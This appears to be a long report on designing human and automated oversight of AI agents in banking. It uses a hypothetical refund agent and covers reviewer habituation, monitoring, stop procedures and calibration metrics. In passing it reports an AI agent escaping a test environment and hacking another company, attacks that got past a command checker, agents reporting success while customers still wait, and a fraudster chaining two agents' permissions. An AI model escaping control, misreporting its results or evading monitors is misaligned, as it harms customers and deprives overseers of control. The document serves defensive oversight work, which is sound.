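Professional reviewers may also become less thorough over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents, with 11,429 reviews over about seven months. The approval rate rose from 28% in the reviewers' earliest reviews to 42% in their latest, while the number of comments per review fell by 22%. Approval rates for code written by people in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

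Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they did not measure code quality. If the agents had improved, approving more of their work with fewer comments would have been reasonable.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias can lead people to follow wrong advice or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) cites a 1999 flight-simulation experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which people using an automated aid missed 41% of the problems it failed to flag, compared with 3% for people who had no aid. An investigator may likewise stop looking for signs of fraud if the agent normally lists them for her.

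Errors are also harder to spot when they are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looking for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. These percentages may not carry over to case files, but an investigator who reviews 96 refunds in a day would also see few errors, perhaps two or three. As the agent improved, she would see even fewer and could become worse at catching them.

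Time pressure makes this worse. If she has five minutes for a case and the merchant's records take four to load, she will probably rely on the agent's summary.

A summary can persuade a reviewer without giving her a way to check it. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct. This seems to conflict with the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which gains over people working alone were larger in experiments where the AI explained its answers.

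Both can be true if the AI is usually right. Return to the 1,000 refunds, and suppose that a fluent explanation halves the investigator's wrongful rejections from about 20 to 10, but lowers her catch rate from 70% to 50%. The total number of wrong decisions falls from 27 to 22, yet the number of wrong refunds she lets through rises from 7 to 12. An experiment that measured only overall accuracy would count the explanation as a success. (Vaccaro and colleagues also describe their finding as exploratory, since the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways.)

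Finally, approving is often easier for the reviewer than rejecting. When she rejects a refund, she has to write down her reasons, the customer may complain and her queue grows, but if she approves a false claim, probably nobody will ever tell her. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals complained about this lack of feedback and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. They also tended to put their employer's interests above their own view of what was fair, so a reviewer who believes her bank mainly wants a short queue may approve refunds to keep it short.

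### Citibank's mistaken Revlon payment

Careful approvers can also all miss the same error, as happened at Citibank in August 2020. The bank administered a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to pay the lenders about US$7.8 million in interest, but it sent them almost US$900 million, most of it the bank's own money. The error did not involve AI. The federal district court in Manhattan described the events in its February 2021 judgment.

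Revlon was restructuring part of the loan. The easiest way to handle this in Citibank's software was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then divert the principal (the amount borrowed) to an internal account so that only the interest left the bank. To divert it, staff had to enter the internal account in three fields, labelled "principal", "front" and "fund", but they filled in only the first.

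The payment required one contractor to enter it, a second to check it, and a senior Citibank manager to give final approval. The court found that all three believed filling in the "principal" field was enough to send the principal to an internal account, although the bank's manual said otherwise. The manager wrote in his approval that the principal was going there.

The software then warned that funds would leave the bank and asked whether to continue. The warning looked normal because some money was supposed to leave and the message did not give the amount. The bank noticed the mistake the next day. Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about US$500 million, and the district court ruled that they could keep it. An appeals court overturned that decision in September 2022.

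The manager did check where the principal was going, but he misunderstood what he saw. He needed to see the total about to leave the bank next to the total that should have left. The first was more than 100 times the second, a difference any of the three could have noticed without understanding the software.

### When a second reviewer helps

With dual authorisation, two reviewers who each miss 30% of errors together miss between 9%, if their mistakes are independent, and 30%, if they miss the same errors. To find the true figure, a bank needs to know how often the second reviewer misses an error that the first has already missed:

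share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses

At Citibank, a shared misunderstanding meant that the second and third approvers added no protection against this error.

Most pairs of reviewers probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose that every investigator misses the same fifth of the disputes agent's errors, perhaps because the bank's training never covered a certain kind of false claim. Each investigator also misses 12.5% of the other errors, so she still misses 30% in total.

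| Relationship between reviewers' mistakes | One reviewer misses | Two miss | Three miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 30% | 9% | 3% |
| A fifth of errors are invisible to everyone | 30% | 21% | 20% |
| Identical | 30% | 30% | 30% |

A third reviewer who shares this blind spot catches almost none of the errors the first two miss. The bank would do better to find out which claims its training leaves out.

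A second review can be worthwhile for large refunds even if the reviewers are only partly independent. Without review, the bank would lose £2,400 a day on refunds over £2,000. A second review of all 20 would cost about £42 a day and prevent a further £210 of losses if the reviewers shared the blind spot, or £504 if they were independent. For the 180 refunds between £200 and £2,000, a second review would cost £375 a day and prevent £544 of losses if the reviewers were independent, but only £227 if they shared the blind spot. It would therefore be worthwhile for these refunds only if the reviewers were fairly independent.

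Anthropic's experiment allows a rough test of whether people and an automatic checker make independent mistakes. The checker missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the checker's, they would have refused 13.6% of those 116, or about 16. They refused only six, so the commands the checker missed seem to have been harder for people too. Together, the testers and the checker stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the checker alone.

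A second reviewer can also make the first less careful. If both relax because they expect the other to catch mistakes, and each catches only 45% of errors, together they miss about 30%. That is about what one reviewer used to miss alone, so the bank pays for a second reviewer without gaining protection.

Reviewers are more likely to make different mistakes if they work from different evidence and neither sees the other's verdict. For a £5,000 refund, one investigator could read the customer's messages and judge the story, while the other checked the merchant's records and the history of the receiving account. Together they might then miss fewer than 9% of errors, because a false story and a suspicious account are different clues to the same fraud. However, if only the story is false, the investigator checking the records cannot catch it. For the largest refunds, both should see all the evidence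 but start from different parts of it.

### Designing the review

The review screen should first show the proposed effect in words that need no interpretation, such as "£840 will leave the bank for an account added three days ago". The original payment, the customer's message and the merchant's record should appear beside it, with the agent's summary below. The Revlon payment is the best argument for this layout, although one case cannot show how many errors the layout would prevent.

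A human reviewer needs to know where the money or data is going. Anthropic's automatic checker provides some further support for this, although it is software and not a human reviewer. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the checker and reported which attacks succeeded. Anthropic then improved it, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it was protecting, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

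For the largest refunds, the bank could ask the investigator to read the evidence and record whether she would pay, and how much, before she sees the agent's proposal. If her answer differed from the agent's, she would have to find out why. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and other ways of making people think before they accept advice. Its 199 participants chose ingredients to make meals healthier, with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Taken together, these designs reduced overreliance on the AI more than explanations alone did, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

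The participants were not experts, and the study did not follow them for months, so bank staff might find ways around the extra step, such as entering "pay" every time. The step also adds time to each review. If it added five minutes to each of the 20 refunds over £2,000, the bank would need another hour and 40 minutes of work a day, which seems reasonable for £100,000 of payments.

Workload limits are easier to justify than to set. The earlier estimate of two investigators for 200 refunds was based on each working eight hours without a break. If the bank limited each person to 60 reviews a day, it would need four investigators, at an extra cost of about £400 a day. Without review, the bank would lose £4,992 a day on those refunds, so each percentage point added to the catch rate would save about £50. The limit would pay for itself if it raised the catch rate from 70% to 78%. The experiments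 do not show whether it would, so the bank should test the limit with some of its staff and measure their catch rates.

Rotating reviewers might prevent the habit that Yu and colleagues describe. They suggest limiting how many of an agent's reviews any one person does and having someone else inspect long runs of approvals, but they tested neither idea. Constant rotation would also leave the bank with fewer people who know how the agent tends to go wrong. It might be better for investigators to review the agent's cases in the morning and investigate disputes themselves in the afternoon. They would keep their skills and get a break from a task in which errors are rare.

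The bank should reward rejections only when they turn out to be well founded. If it paid £5 for every rejected refund, investigators would soon reject good claims. It could instead have an experienced colleague check a sample of both approvals and rejections and tell each investigator what she got right. Financial incentives alone may do little. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had a financial reason to choose well, but those with AI advice earned no more than those without it. They received no feedback, so they could not learn when the advice was worth following.

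Gaudeul and colleagues also recommend guidelines on when to override an AI and a way for staff to justify doing so. The bank might tell investigators to reject a refund if the agent matched two merchants by name alone. Recording the reasons would help the bank detect bias among reviewers, such as writing "story not credible" far more often about customers with foreign names. The Financial Stability Board's draft suggests analysing overrides to improve both the AI system and the oversight process. If investigators rejected 30 refunds in a month because of the same faulty merchant match, the bank should correct the match instead of relying on investigators to keep catching the error.

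Reviewers also need the power to stop more than one case at a time. An investigator who finds three duplicate refunds from the same merchant in one morning should be able to hold all refunds involving that merchant without first asking a manager. The experiments provide little evidence about this power, because participants could only choose between applicants or answer one request at a time. The bank should expect some false alarms. It should not penalise a reviewer who had a good reason to stop the payments, because she would then probably let the next suspicious batch through.

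## Monitoring agents, stopping them and repairing the damage

The disputes agent issues most of its refunds before anyone has looked at them. The bank has to monitor the agent as it works so that staff can stop a fault early and compensate the customers it has already harmed. Staff may have little time to act. The Financial Stability Board warned in its June draft that risks from autonomous AI can "materialise at great speed", according to The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*.

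### What to watch in a running agent

The bank could watch the disputes agent's actions, tool access, intermediate steps, totals and effects on customers. The warning signs below are invented.

| What the bank watches | Possible warning sign | When it might appear |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | The agent pays twice in one case | Within seconds |
| Tool access | Searches of other people's messages rise from 2 a day to 40 | The same day |
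| Intermediate steps | The average case grows from 12 steps to 19 | The same day |
| Totals | Refunds for one merchant reach five times their usual level | Within hours |
| Customer outcomes | Appeals against refusals succeed twice as often as before | After weeks |

A bank that checks only final outputs will notice some faults late. At step 8, the agent confirms that the merchant has not already returned the money. Suppose a new version of the model skips this check, and merchants have already returned the money in 3% of cases. In the first hour, the agent skips 250 checks but makes only seven or eight wrong payments, because the other refunds were correct anyway. A reviewer who saw only the decisions would have to find those few among 250, whereas a program that counted the agent's calls to the merchant database would show the change after about 20 cases.

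The Financial Stability Board suggests in its draft that firms look for signs of "scope creep" in an agent's use of tools, such as reading more customer records than the task requires. It also suggests recording the agent's reasoning at each decision, the data and tools it used, and how it interpreted success. The last of these is easy to overlook, but an agent that treats a closed case as a success may report excellent results while customers are still waiting for their money. The tool calls are better evidence than the agent's written reasoning because ordinary software records the calls.

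Staff should also watch the systems the agent connects to. The FSB's final report lists disruption to connected systems as a possible result of an agent's unpredictable behaviour, according to PYMNTS. If the disputes agent got stuck in a loop and searched the merchant database thousands of times a minute, it might slow the database for the bank's fraud team even if it made no wrong payments.

*The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) argues that agents need real-time oversight and that periodic reviews are insufficient. Real-time oversight is needed to catch a skipped check, but the paper goes too far in calling traditional monitoring obsolete. If 40 people a day claim refunds with the same false story, no single payment looks odd, and staff may see the pattern only when they read a month of refund reasons together.

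Wherever possible, the bank should decide before launch which results will count as warnings. In its draft, the FSB prefers this to judging results afterwards, though it accepts that setting criteria in advance is harder for agents. Otherwise, a manager who first sees the success rate of appeals after it has doubled may convince herself that the new level is normal.

### AI that watches other AI

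An agent can take hundreds of steps and make a mistake at any of them. According to The Asian Banker, the FSB accepts in its draft that monitoring those steps may sometimes require another AI agent. A second model could check all 24,000 steps the disputes agent takes each day, not just whole cases, and hold a suspicious payment within seconds.

False alarms accumulate over a case just as errors do. If the monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of correct steps, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag 1 − 0.995¹², or about 5.8%, of correct 12-step cases. That is about 114 cases a day, or nine and a half hours of checking at five minutes each. Investigators who see so many false alarms may learn to dismiss real alarms too.

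A monitor can also miss a slow change if it compares each week only with the one before. If the agent's searches of other people's messages grew by 5% a week, no week would look unusual, but after a year the agent would be making more than 12 times as many searches. Comparing its current behaviour with a fixed record from launch would reveal the growth.

Failures are hardest to deal with when the monitor and the agent share them, for example when the same fraudster's message misleads both. A monitor that reads only the agent's summary would not see the evidence that the agent misread. Kurshan and colleagues recommend varied and independent monitoring components, so that an attacker who takes over a few of them cannot disable the rest. Some of these can be very simple, such as a program that counts the payments in each case. It cannot detect a false story, but it keeps counting regardless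 of what a customer writes.

The bank also needs an alert for when the monitor itself stops working. Otherwise staff could mistake its silence for a quiet day.

### What each minute of delay costs

Suppose a fault makes the disputes agent pay £199.99 on every case, whatever the customer claimed, and the software that should compare each refund with the original payment has failed too. At 250 cases an hour, the agent pays out about £50,000 an hour. For simplicity, the example treats all of it as lost.

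| Time until the agent stops | Wrong payments | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 21 | £4,200 |
| 30 minutes | 125 | £25,000 |
| 2.6 hours | 650 | £130,000 |
| 8 hours | 2,000 | £400,000 |

If nobody intervened, the £130,000 daily cap on small refunds would stop the agent after 2.6 hours. An hourly cap of £18,000 would stop it after about 22 minutes.

Staff have to notice the fault, decide to act and make the agent stop, and each step adds to the delay. The bank would lose £25,000 over 30 minutes if an alert took 10 minutes to arrive, the investigator spent 15 minutes finding a manager with the authority to act, and withdrawing the agent's access took another five. Letting the investigator pause payments herself would save £12,500 of that with the same technology.

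She can justify a pause without being certain that the fault is real. A half-hour pause delays about 125 refunds. If each delay costs the bank £5 in staff time and goodwill, the pause costs £625. If the fault is real, the pause prevents a £25,000 loss. On average, pausing is worthwhile if the chance of a real fault is above 625 ÷ 25,000, or 2.5%.

The same calculation can show that a general pause would cost more than it saves. The duplicate refunds described earlier cost about £9,500 a day, or £594 in half an hour, slightly less than the cost of the pause. Even if the investigator were certain of that fault, she would do better to hold only the refunds with the unfamiliar merchant code.

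### Ways to intervene

A firm can shut an agent down completely or, as the FSB's draft also describes, move its work to people in stages. For the disputes agent, the stages might look like this:

| Intervention | What the agent may still do | Who can order it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limits | Pay refunds under £50 without approval | Any investigator, or the software automatically |
| Partial hold | Handle every case except those involving one merchant | Any investigator, or the software automatically |
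| Read-only operation | Investigate and recommend, but not pay, send emails or block cards | Any investigator |
| Handover to staff | Finish its open cases, but take no new ones | The head of operations |
| Full shutdown | Nothing | The duty manager or the security team |

The head of operations is the one who orders a handover, because she has to find the staff for it. Someone authorized to order a shutdown must be on duty whenever the agent is running. Restarting the agent should require more authority than stopping it, for example the agreement of a risk manager outside the disputes team, because that team's growing queue gives it a reason to hurry.

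Staff have to choose an intervention that stops the particular harm the agent is causing. Switching an agent to read-only access stops wrong payments at once, but does not stop it from reading private messages. If the agent is wrongly refusing claims, a lower payment limit could leave even more customers without their money.

The stop must also work without the agent's cooperation, so software outside the model should cut off its access to tools. CNA reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI says it did not identify its agents as the likely attackers until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Switching off an agent's known connections may not be enough if it has gained others.

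Withdrawing an agent's access can take longer than expected if it has passed work to other agents or queued payments. *Stephen T independent response*, a reply to the FSB's consultation, asks for a defined time limit from the decision to full deactivation, which a firm can then test.

The disputes agent might be handling 20 cases when it is shut down. In those that have not reached step 10, no money has moved, and an investigator can start again from the file. A case is harder to recover if the agent has sent the payment instruction but has not yet emailed the customer or written up the file, because an investigator who sees no record of a refund may pay it again. To prevent this, the bank can give each refund a unique reference and have the payment interface reject any reference it has already used. Staff then finish the emails and records in the open cases by hand.

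Whether people can take over depends mostly on how many of them know the work. If investigating a dispute from scratch takes 20 minutes, one person can handle 24 cases a day, and the bank would need about 83 people for all 2,000. In read-only operation, with the agent still preparing the cases, 21 would be enough. But read-only operation doesn't help if the agent's investigations are at fault, because the investigators would be relying on badly gathered evidence.

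A bank could train staff from other departments to take over if an agent fails, since no bank will keep 83 investigators idle for that purpose. Those staff could work through real disputes by hand several times a year. The bank could also decide in advance which cases go first, such as those with a legal deadline and those of customers who have no other money. It might refund small claims provisionally under a fixed rule and investigate them later. It would pay some false claims that way, but it would be less likely to miss the deadline for genuine ones.

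### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the US brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through a fault in its trading software, which was conventional and not an AI agent. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the securities markets, investigated and settled the case with the order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the source for the account below. Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

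Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. An old SMARS function for doing this, Power Peg, counted the shares already bought or sold and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting to another part of the program, so Power Peg would no longer stop at the right point if it ran. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the change.

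In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new SMARS code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. Knight did not have a second person check the work.

An internal system sent the first warnings at about 8:01 on 1 August. By the time the market opened at 9:30, it had sent 97 emails to a group of staff, referring to SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts. Staff generally did not read them when they arrived, and nobody acted on them.

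After the market opened, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth received 212 customer orders that activated Power Peg, and it kept sending orders to the market for shares that Knight had already bought or sold. Another part of Knight's systems detected that the customers' orders were complete but did not send this information to SMARS. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks and lost roughly $10 million a minute.

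Senior staff saw a large position building in an account that held trades the system could not match to an order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop trading. The risk monitor did not display the limits or raise automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Because several sources fed the account, staff could not quickly tell where the trades were coming from.

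Knight had no procedure for such an incident, so its technicians looked for the fault while the system went on trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This activated Power Peg on those servers too and made the problem worse.

### Trading rules and what they offer for agents

US brokers already had a rule for this kind of failure. The SEC's Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, requires brokers with market access to have controls reasonably designed to block erroneous or duplicate orders, and orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. Brokers must also document their controls, review them regularly and have the chief executive certify them each year.

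Knight's staff had concluded that the firm complied with the rule. They listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement with Knight, the agency's first enforcement action under the rule. A bank could make the same mistake with an agent if it tested its existing controls without checking whether any were missing.

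EU rules are more specific about stopping algorithms. Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018, requires firms that use algorithms to trade to have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately. Both the trader in charge and an independent risk function must monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of the relevant event. The firm must also limit how many times an algorithm can repeat a strategy. When the algorithm reaches the limit, the system disables it until a designated member of staff switches it back on.

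That last control would suit the disputes agent. If the agent made 20 refunds for one merchant within an hour, the software could hold the next refund until an investigator had looked at those 20. The independent second watcher and the rule that only a designated person may restart the system are also worth copying.

An alert sent to a group at a bank may go unread, as Knight's emails did, if nobody in the group is responsible for it. Each alert therefore needs a named person on duty and a deadline after which the software acts without waiting for that person. Knight's failed repair suggests that staff should cut the system off from the outside world before looking for the cause. It also shows that going back to an earlier version is not necessarily safe. If the bank restored last month's model but kept this month's tools, it would be running a combination that nobody had tested.

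Other lessons from Knight apply less well to the disputes agent. Knight could have compared the shares customers ordered with the shares it traded, and any excess would have been an error. The disputes agent's refunds can't be checked this way, because nobody knows in advance how much it should refund. A broker that cancels its unexecuted orders usually does its customers limited harm, but a bank that stops paying refunds leaves people without money and may break the law. Knight could also sell its unwanted shares at a loss, whereas a bank cannot take back an email sent to the wrong customer.

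Speed also differs. The disputes agent makes about one payment every 14 seconds, so an alert within a minute would usually be soon enough.

### When several agents cause harm together

A firm that monitors each agent separately can miss harm caused by the way they interact. Suppose the disputes agent labels payments that customers do not recognise as "possible fraud". A fraud agent gives a higher risk score to anyone with three such labels in a year, and a credit agent lowers the limits of customers with high scores. Each agent follows its rules and passes its tests, but a customer who correctly disputes three payments to a dishonest merchant loses part of her credit limit.

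*Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026), from the AI laboratory of the Spanish bank Santander, proves that passing such local checks does not guarantee an acceptable overall result. In its example, lending agents subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each applicant's estimated score, and their monitors check only that applicants with equal final scores get the same decision.

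Suppose people with long and short credit histories are equally creditworthy, and both groups have estimated scores spread evenly from 500 to 700. An applicant needs a score of at least 600 after the penalty to get a loan. People with long histories lose 20 points, so they need an estimate of at least 620, and 40% of them succeed. People with short histories lose 60 points, so they need at least 660, and only 20% succeed. They are half as likely to get a loan, even though every agent passes its check on every decision.

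The proof is sound but modest, as the researchers acknowledge. A single lending agent with the same penalty would produce the same gap, so the example mainly shows that the check was too narrow. They also describe failures that require several agents, including permissions that are valid separately but together allow something the bank never authorised. For example, the bank might bar the disputes agent from changing account details but let a customer service agent do so. A fraudster could then persuade the customer service agent to change the account details and the disputes agent to pay into the new account.

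To detect joint effects, de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose comparing the observed results of all the agents together with the expected ones. One candidate measure is:

M₂ = 1 − D ÷ log 2

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. M₂ is 1 if the observed and expected results match exactly and 0 if they don't overlap at all.

A small fall in M₂ can reflect harm to many customers. Suppose the bank expects 2% of its 2,000 daily disputes to be followed by a cut in the customer's credit limit, and the share doubles to 4%. Forty more people a day are worse off, but M₂ falls only to about 0.9975. On an ordinary day, chance alone would leave it at about 0.9999. An alarm set at 0.95 would miss this change, so the bank has to base the threshold on how much M₂ normally varies.

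In one of the researchers' simulations, a monitor of this kind gave a warning earlier than one that waited for a prohibited outcome. They built the scenario to illustrate the mechanism and do not claim that their design works in a real bank. They say evidence against it would include agents that bypass the controls, or interventions that harm customers more than the fault does.

A bank can start more simply by tracking customers across agents. It could compare the credit limits of customers who won a dispute with those of similar customers who never had a dispute. It should also make one manager responsible for the combined result, because the owners of the three agents could each truthfully say that their own agent had worked as designed.

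Some patterns may be visible only in data from several firms. If fraudsters send 40 false claims a day to each of five banks, no bank sees all 200. Kurshan and colleagues propose that regulators run their own agents to collect anonymised data from many firms and look for such patterns. Firms and regulators would first have to agree who may see the data and who must act on a warning.

### Repairing the damage

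After stopping the agent, the bank has to find everyone the agent harmed. In the duplicate-refund example, the agent handled 120,000 cases in 60 working days and paid 3,600 of them twice. If the log contains the merchant database's original replies, staff can search for the misread code and find the affected cases the same day. If it contains only the agent's summaries, they may have to check all 120,000 cases, which would take 10,000 hours at five minutes each.

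The money may be hard to recover. The FSB acknowledged in its draft, as quoted by Stephen T, that undoing an agent's actions "can be difficult or impossible". The bank could ask customers to return the duplicate payments, but English law may protect someone who has already spent the money in good faith. Taking it back automatically could leave a customer unable to pay her rent because of the bank's mistake. Because the amounts average £158, the bank might reasonably write off the smaller ones and agree repayment plans for the larger ones.

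The bank should start with the customers the agent wrongly refused. Most will not have complained, so the bank has to reopen their cases without waiting for complaints. In the UK, the Consumer Duty requires a firm that finds it has caused retail customers foreseeable harm to take appropriate action, which can include redress, whether or not anyone complained. Paying the original £60 may not be enough. If the refusal caused a missed bill and a £12 charge, the bank should also cover the charge and correct any mark on the customer's credit record.

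The bank should not let the agent repair its own mistakes unsupervised, because every correction is a new action that can go wrong. Staff can try the repair on 20 cases, check the results, and then run the rest in batches.

Some incidents must also go to the authorities, and the deadlines are short:

- Under the GDPR, a firm must report a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless it is unlikely to put people's rights at risk.
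- Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, a financial firm must send a first notification within four hours of classifying a technology incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it.
- US banks must notify their federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that a sufficiently serious computer-security incident has occurred.

An agent's mistake does not always fit these definitions. If the agent emails one customer's payment history to another, that is clearly a data breach. If a fraudster manipulates the agent through a message, the bank can fairly easily treat this as a security incident. But if the agent misreads a new rule while every system works normally, it is less clear that the technology rules apply. The bank may still have to tell its supervisor under broader duties. It should decide in advance who makes that judgement, because an incident may leave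 only four hours to make it.

Finally, once the bank has repaired the fault, it needs to look for similar ones in its other agents. In October 2011, less than a year before its trading collapse, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the live market. It fixed that problem but did not broadly consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. After the duplicate refunds, the bank should therefore find out which other agents read the same merchant database and how each handles an unfamiliar code.

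## Showing that oversight is calibrated and works

An examiner may ask the bank why it lets the disputes agent pay small refunds alone, and how it knows that its investigators catch errors in the large ones. To answer, the bank needs a defensible case, which is a written record that links the agent's ratings to the controls the bank chose, gives evidence that those controls work, and states the remaining risk and the name of the person who accepted it.

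| Link | Records | What an examiner or auditor could test |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | The agent's possible actions, the worst result of each, the ratings and who challenged them | Compare the list with the permissions in the live software |
| Choice of controls | The reason for each control, and the alternatives the bank rejected | Recalculate the £200 threshold with the latest error rate |
| Controls in operation | Software settings, approval logs and every change to a limit | Submit a false £5,000 claim in a copy of the bank's systems |
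| Evidence | Results of error tests, random samples and stop drills, including the failures | Rework some of the cases that reviewers approved |
| Remaining risk | Expected losses and harm to customers, with a name, a date and an expiry date | Ask that person what she accepted and on what evidence |

The rejected alternatives show that the bank made a choice. For example, it decided against reviewing every refund because the extra investigators would cost more than they saved. If the agent's error rate later doubled, the investigators would prevent £3,628 of losses a day, almost enough to cover their cost. Staff who had kept the calculation would know to reconsider the option.

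The Financial Stability Board's June draft describes a large international bank that built a machine learning model for its trading business but postponed it and kept its existing non-AI model. The new model did not consistently beat the old one in tests, and its training data did not represent the data it would receive in use. EthicAI (2026), a British company that sells independent AI assurance, points out in its response to the consultation that this is the draft's only example of a bank deciding against a system.

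### Six measures

The table below covers an invented month of 20 working days, in which the disputes agent handles 40,000 cases. An escalation is any refund the software holds for a person. For simplicity, the table counts only escalations caused by the £200 approval trigger.

| Measure | Formula | Disputes agent |
|---|---|---|
| Review coverage | Actions reviewed before they take effect ÷ all actions | 4,000 ÷ 40,000 = 10% |
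| Catch rate | Wrong actions that reviewers stop ÷ wrong actions put before them | 35 ÷ 50 = 70% |
| Override rate | Reviewed actions that reviewers change or reject ÷ all reviewed actions | 145 ÷ 4,000 = 3.6% |
| Share of escalations that were warranted | Escalated actions that were wrong ÷ all escalated actions | 96 ÷ 4,000 = 2.4% |
| Share of harmful cases escalated | Wrong actions escalated ÷ all wrong actions | 96 ÷ 960 = 10% |
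| Time to stop | Time of the agent's last harmful action − time of its first | Usually 9 minutes, 41 at worst |

The 70% catch rate comes from a test with 50 errors the bank planted. The bank has to estimate the number of real errors, because nobody sees all of them. Investigators stopped 67 wrong refunds during the month. If they caught 70% of the wrong refunds they saw, they saw about 96. For the smaller refunds, another investigator reworked a random sample of 1,800 and found 30 wrong. If she also recognises 70% of errors, the sample contained about 43, or 2.4%, which suggests about 860 among all 36,000 small refunds.

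A bank that reported only its 70% catch rate would give a flattering picture. The share of wrong refunds that review stops is:

share of harmful cases escalated × catch rate

This comes to 7% by number, because investigators never see most of the wrong refunds before the money leaves. By value it is 46%, because they review the largest refunds. EthicAI recommends evaluating the people and the AI as a single system, and the product of these two measures is a simple way to start.

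"Warranted" needs a definition. The table counts an escalation as warranted only if the refund was wrong, but checking a correct £5,000 refund may still have been sensible given what the bank knew at the time. A bank could instead ask an experienced investigator whether each case needed a person's judgement, which would produce a higher but less objective figure.

To measure time to stop, the bank can introduce a fault into a copy of its systems without warning the staff on duty. Suppose five drills take 6, 7, 9, 11 and 41 minutes. In the slowest, the duty manager is ill and her deputy does not know he can order a shutdown. Reporting only the average of about 15 minutes would hide the 41-minute drill. If the fault were the one that pays £199.99 on every case, taking 41 minutes to stop it would cost the bank about £34,000.

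### What a low override rate means

Suppose the override rate falls from 3.6% to 1%. The agent may have improved, or the investigators may have started approving refunds by habit. Either can produce the same approval log, as these figures for 1,000 reviewed refunds show.

| | The agent has improved | Reviewers approve by habit |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds | 7 | 24 |
| Wrong refunds that reviewers reject | 5 | 5 |
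| Correct refunds that reviewers reject | 5 | 5 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong refunds that the bank pays | 2 | 19 |

A bank can distinguish careful investigators from habitual approvers by planting a known number of errors. If it plants 50 wrong refunds among the genuine ones, careful investigators might stop 35 (70%) and habitual approvers only 10 (20%). The bank can then use the catch rate to estimate how often the agent is wrong. If investigators reject five of the agent's own errors in 1,000 refunds, a 70% catch rate suggests that about seven were wrong, and a 20% catch rate suggests about 25.

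Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose regular tests of this kind in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*. They suggest showing reviewers proposals that contain a material error and using software to intercept those proposals before they take effect. They also suggest examining how long reviewers take, how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal, and whether the screen shows what the proposed action will affect.

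Approval time is a useful warning sign. If an investigator approves refunds in 20 seconds when the merchant's records take four minutes to load, she cannot have read them. But a slow approval proves little, since she may have left the case open while doing something else. Staff who know that the bank counts edits can also make trivial ones. Finding an error is harder to fake when staff don't know where it is.

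If the logs show that reviewers approve actions without checking them, Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent by how it works in practice, even if the software requires approval. On the bank's scale, an agent that sends every refund to a clerk for approval has an autonomy rating of 2. If the clerk approves every refund without checking it, the agent is effectively at 4, and the bank's record of residual risk is wrong.

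### How much a test can prove

Fifty planted errors are a small sample, so the true catch rate could differ from 70%. The Wilson interval, a standard method for estimating a share from a limited number of trials, gives a plausible range:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share caught, n is the number of planted errors, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 35 out of 50, the interval runs from about 56% to 81%. For 10 out of 50, it runs from 11% to 33%, so the test easily distinguishes careful reviewers from those who approve out of habit. It detects a decline from 70% to 60% much less reliably.

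The Financial Stability Board's draft describes firms that set thresholds for results that are acceptable, need investigation or indicate a serious problem. The bank should also decide in advance how to treat uncertainty. If it requires a catch rate of at least 60%, a result of 35 out of 50 (70%) meets that requirement, but the lower end of its confidence interval falls below 60%. With 70 out of 100, the rate is the same and the lower end is just above 60%.

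Suppose experienced investigators rework 300 of the agent's cases, chosen at random, and find no errors. If 1% of all cases were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The bank can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. For error-free samples of other sizes, dividing three by the number of cases gives roughly the upper limit on the error rate at the same confidence.

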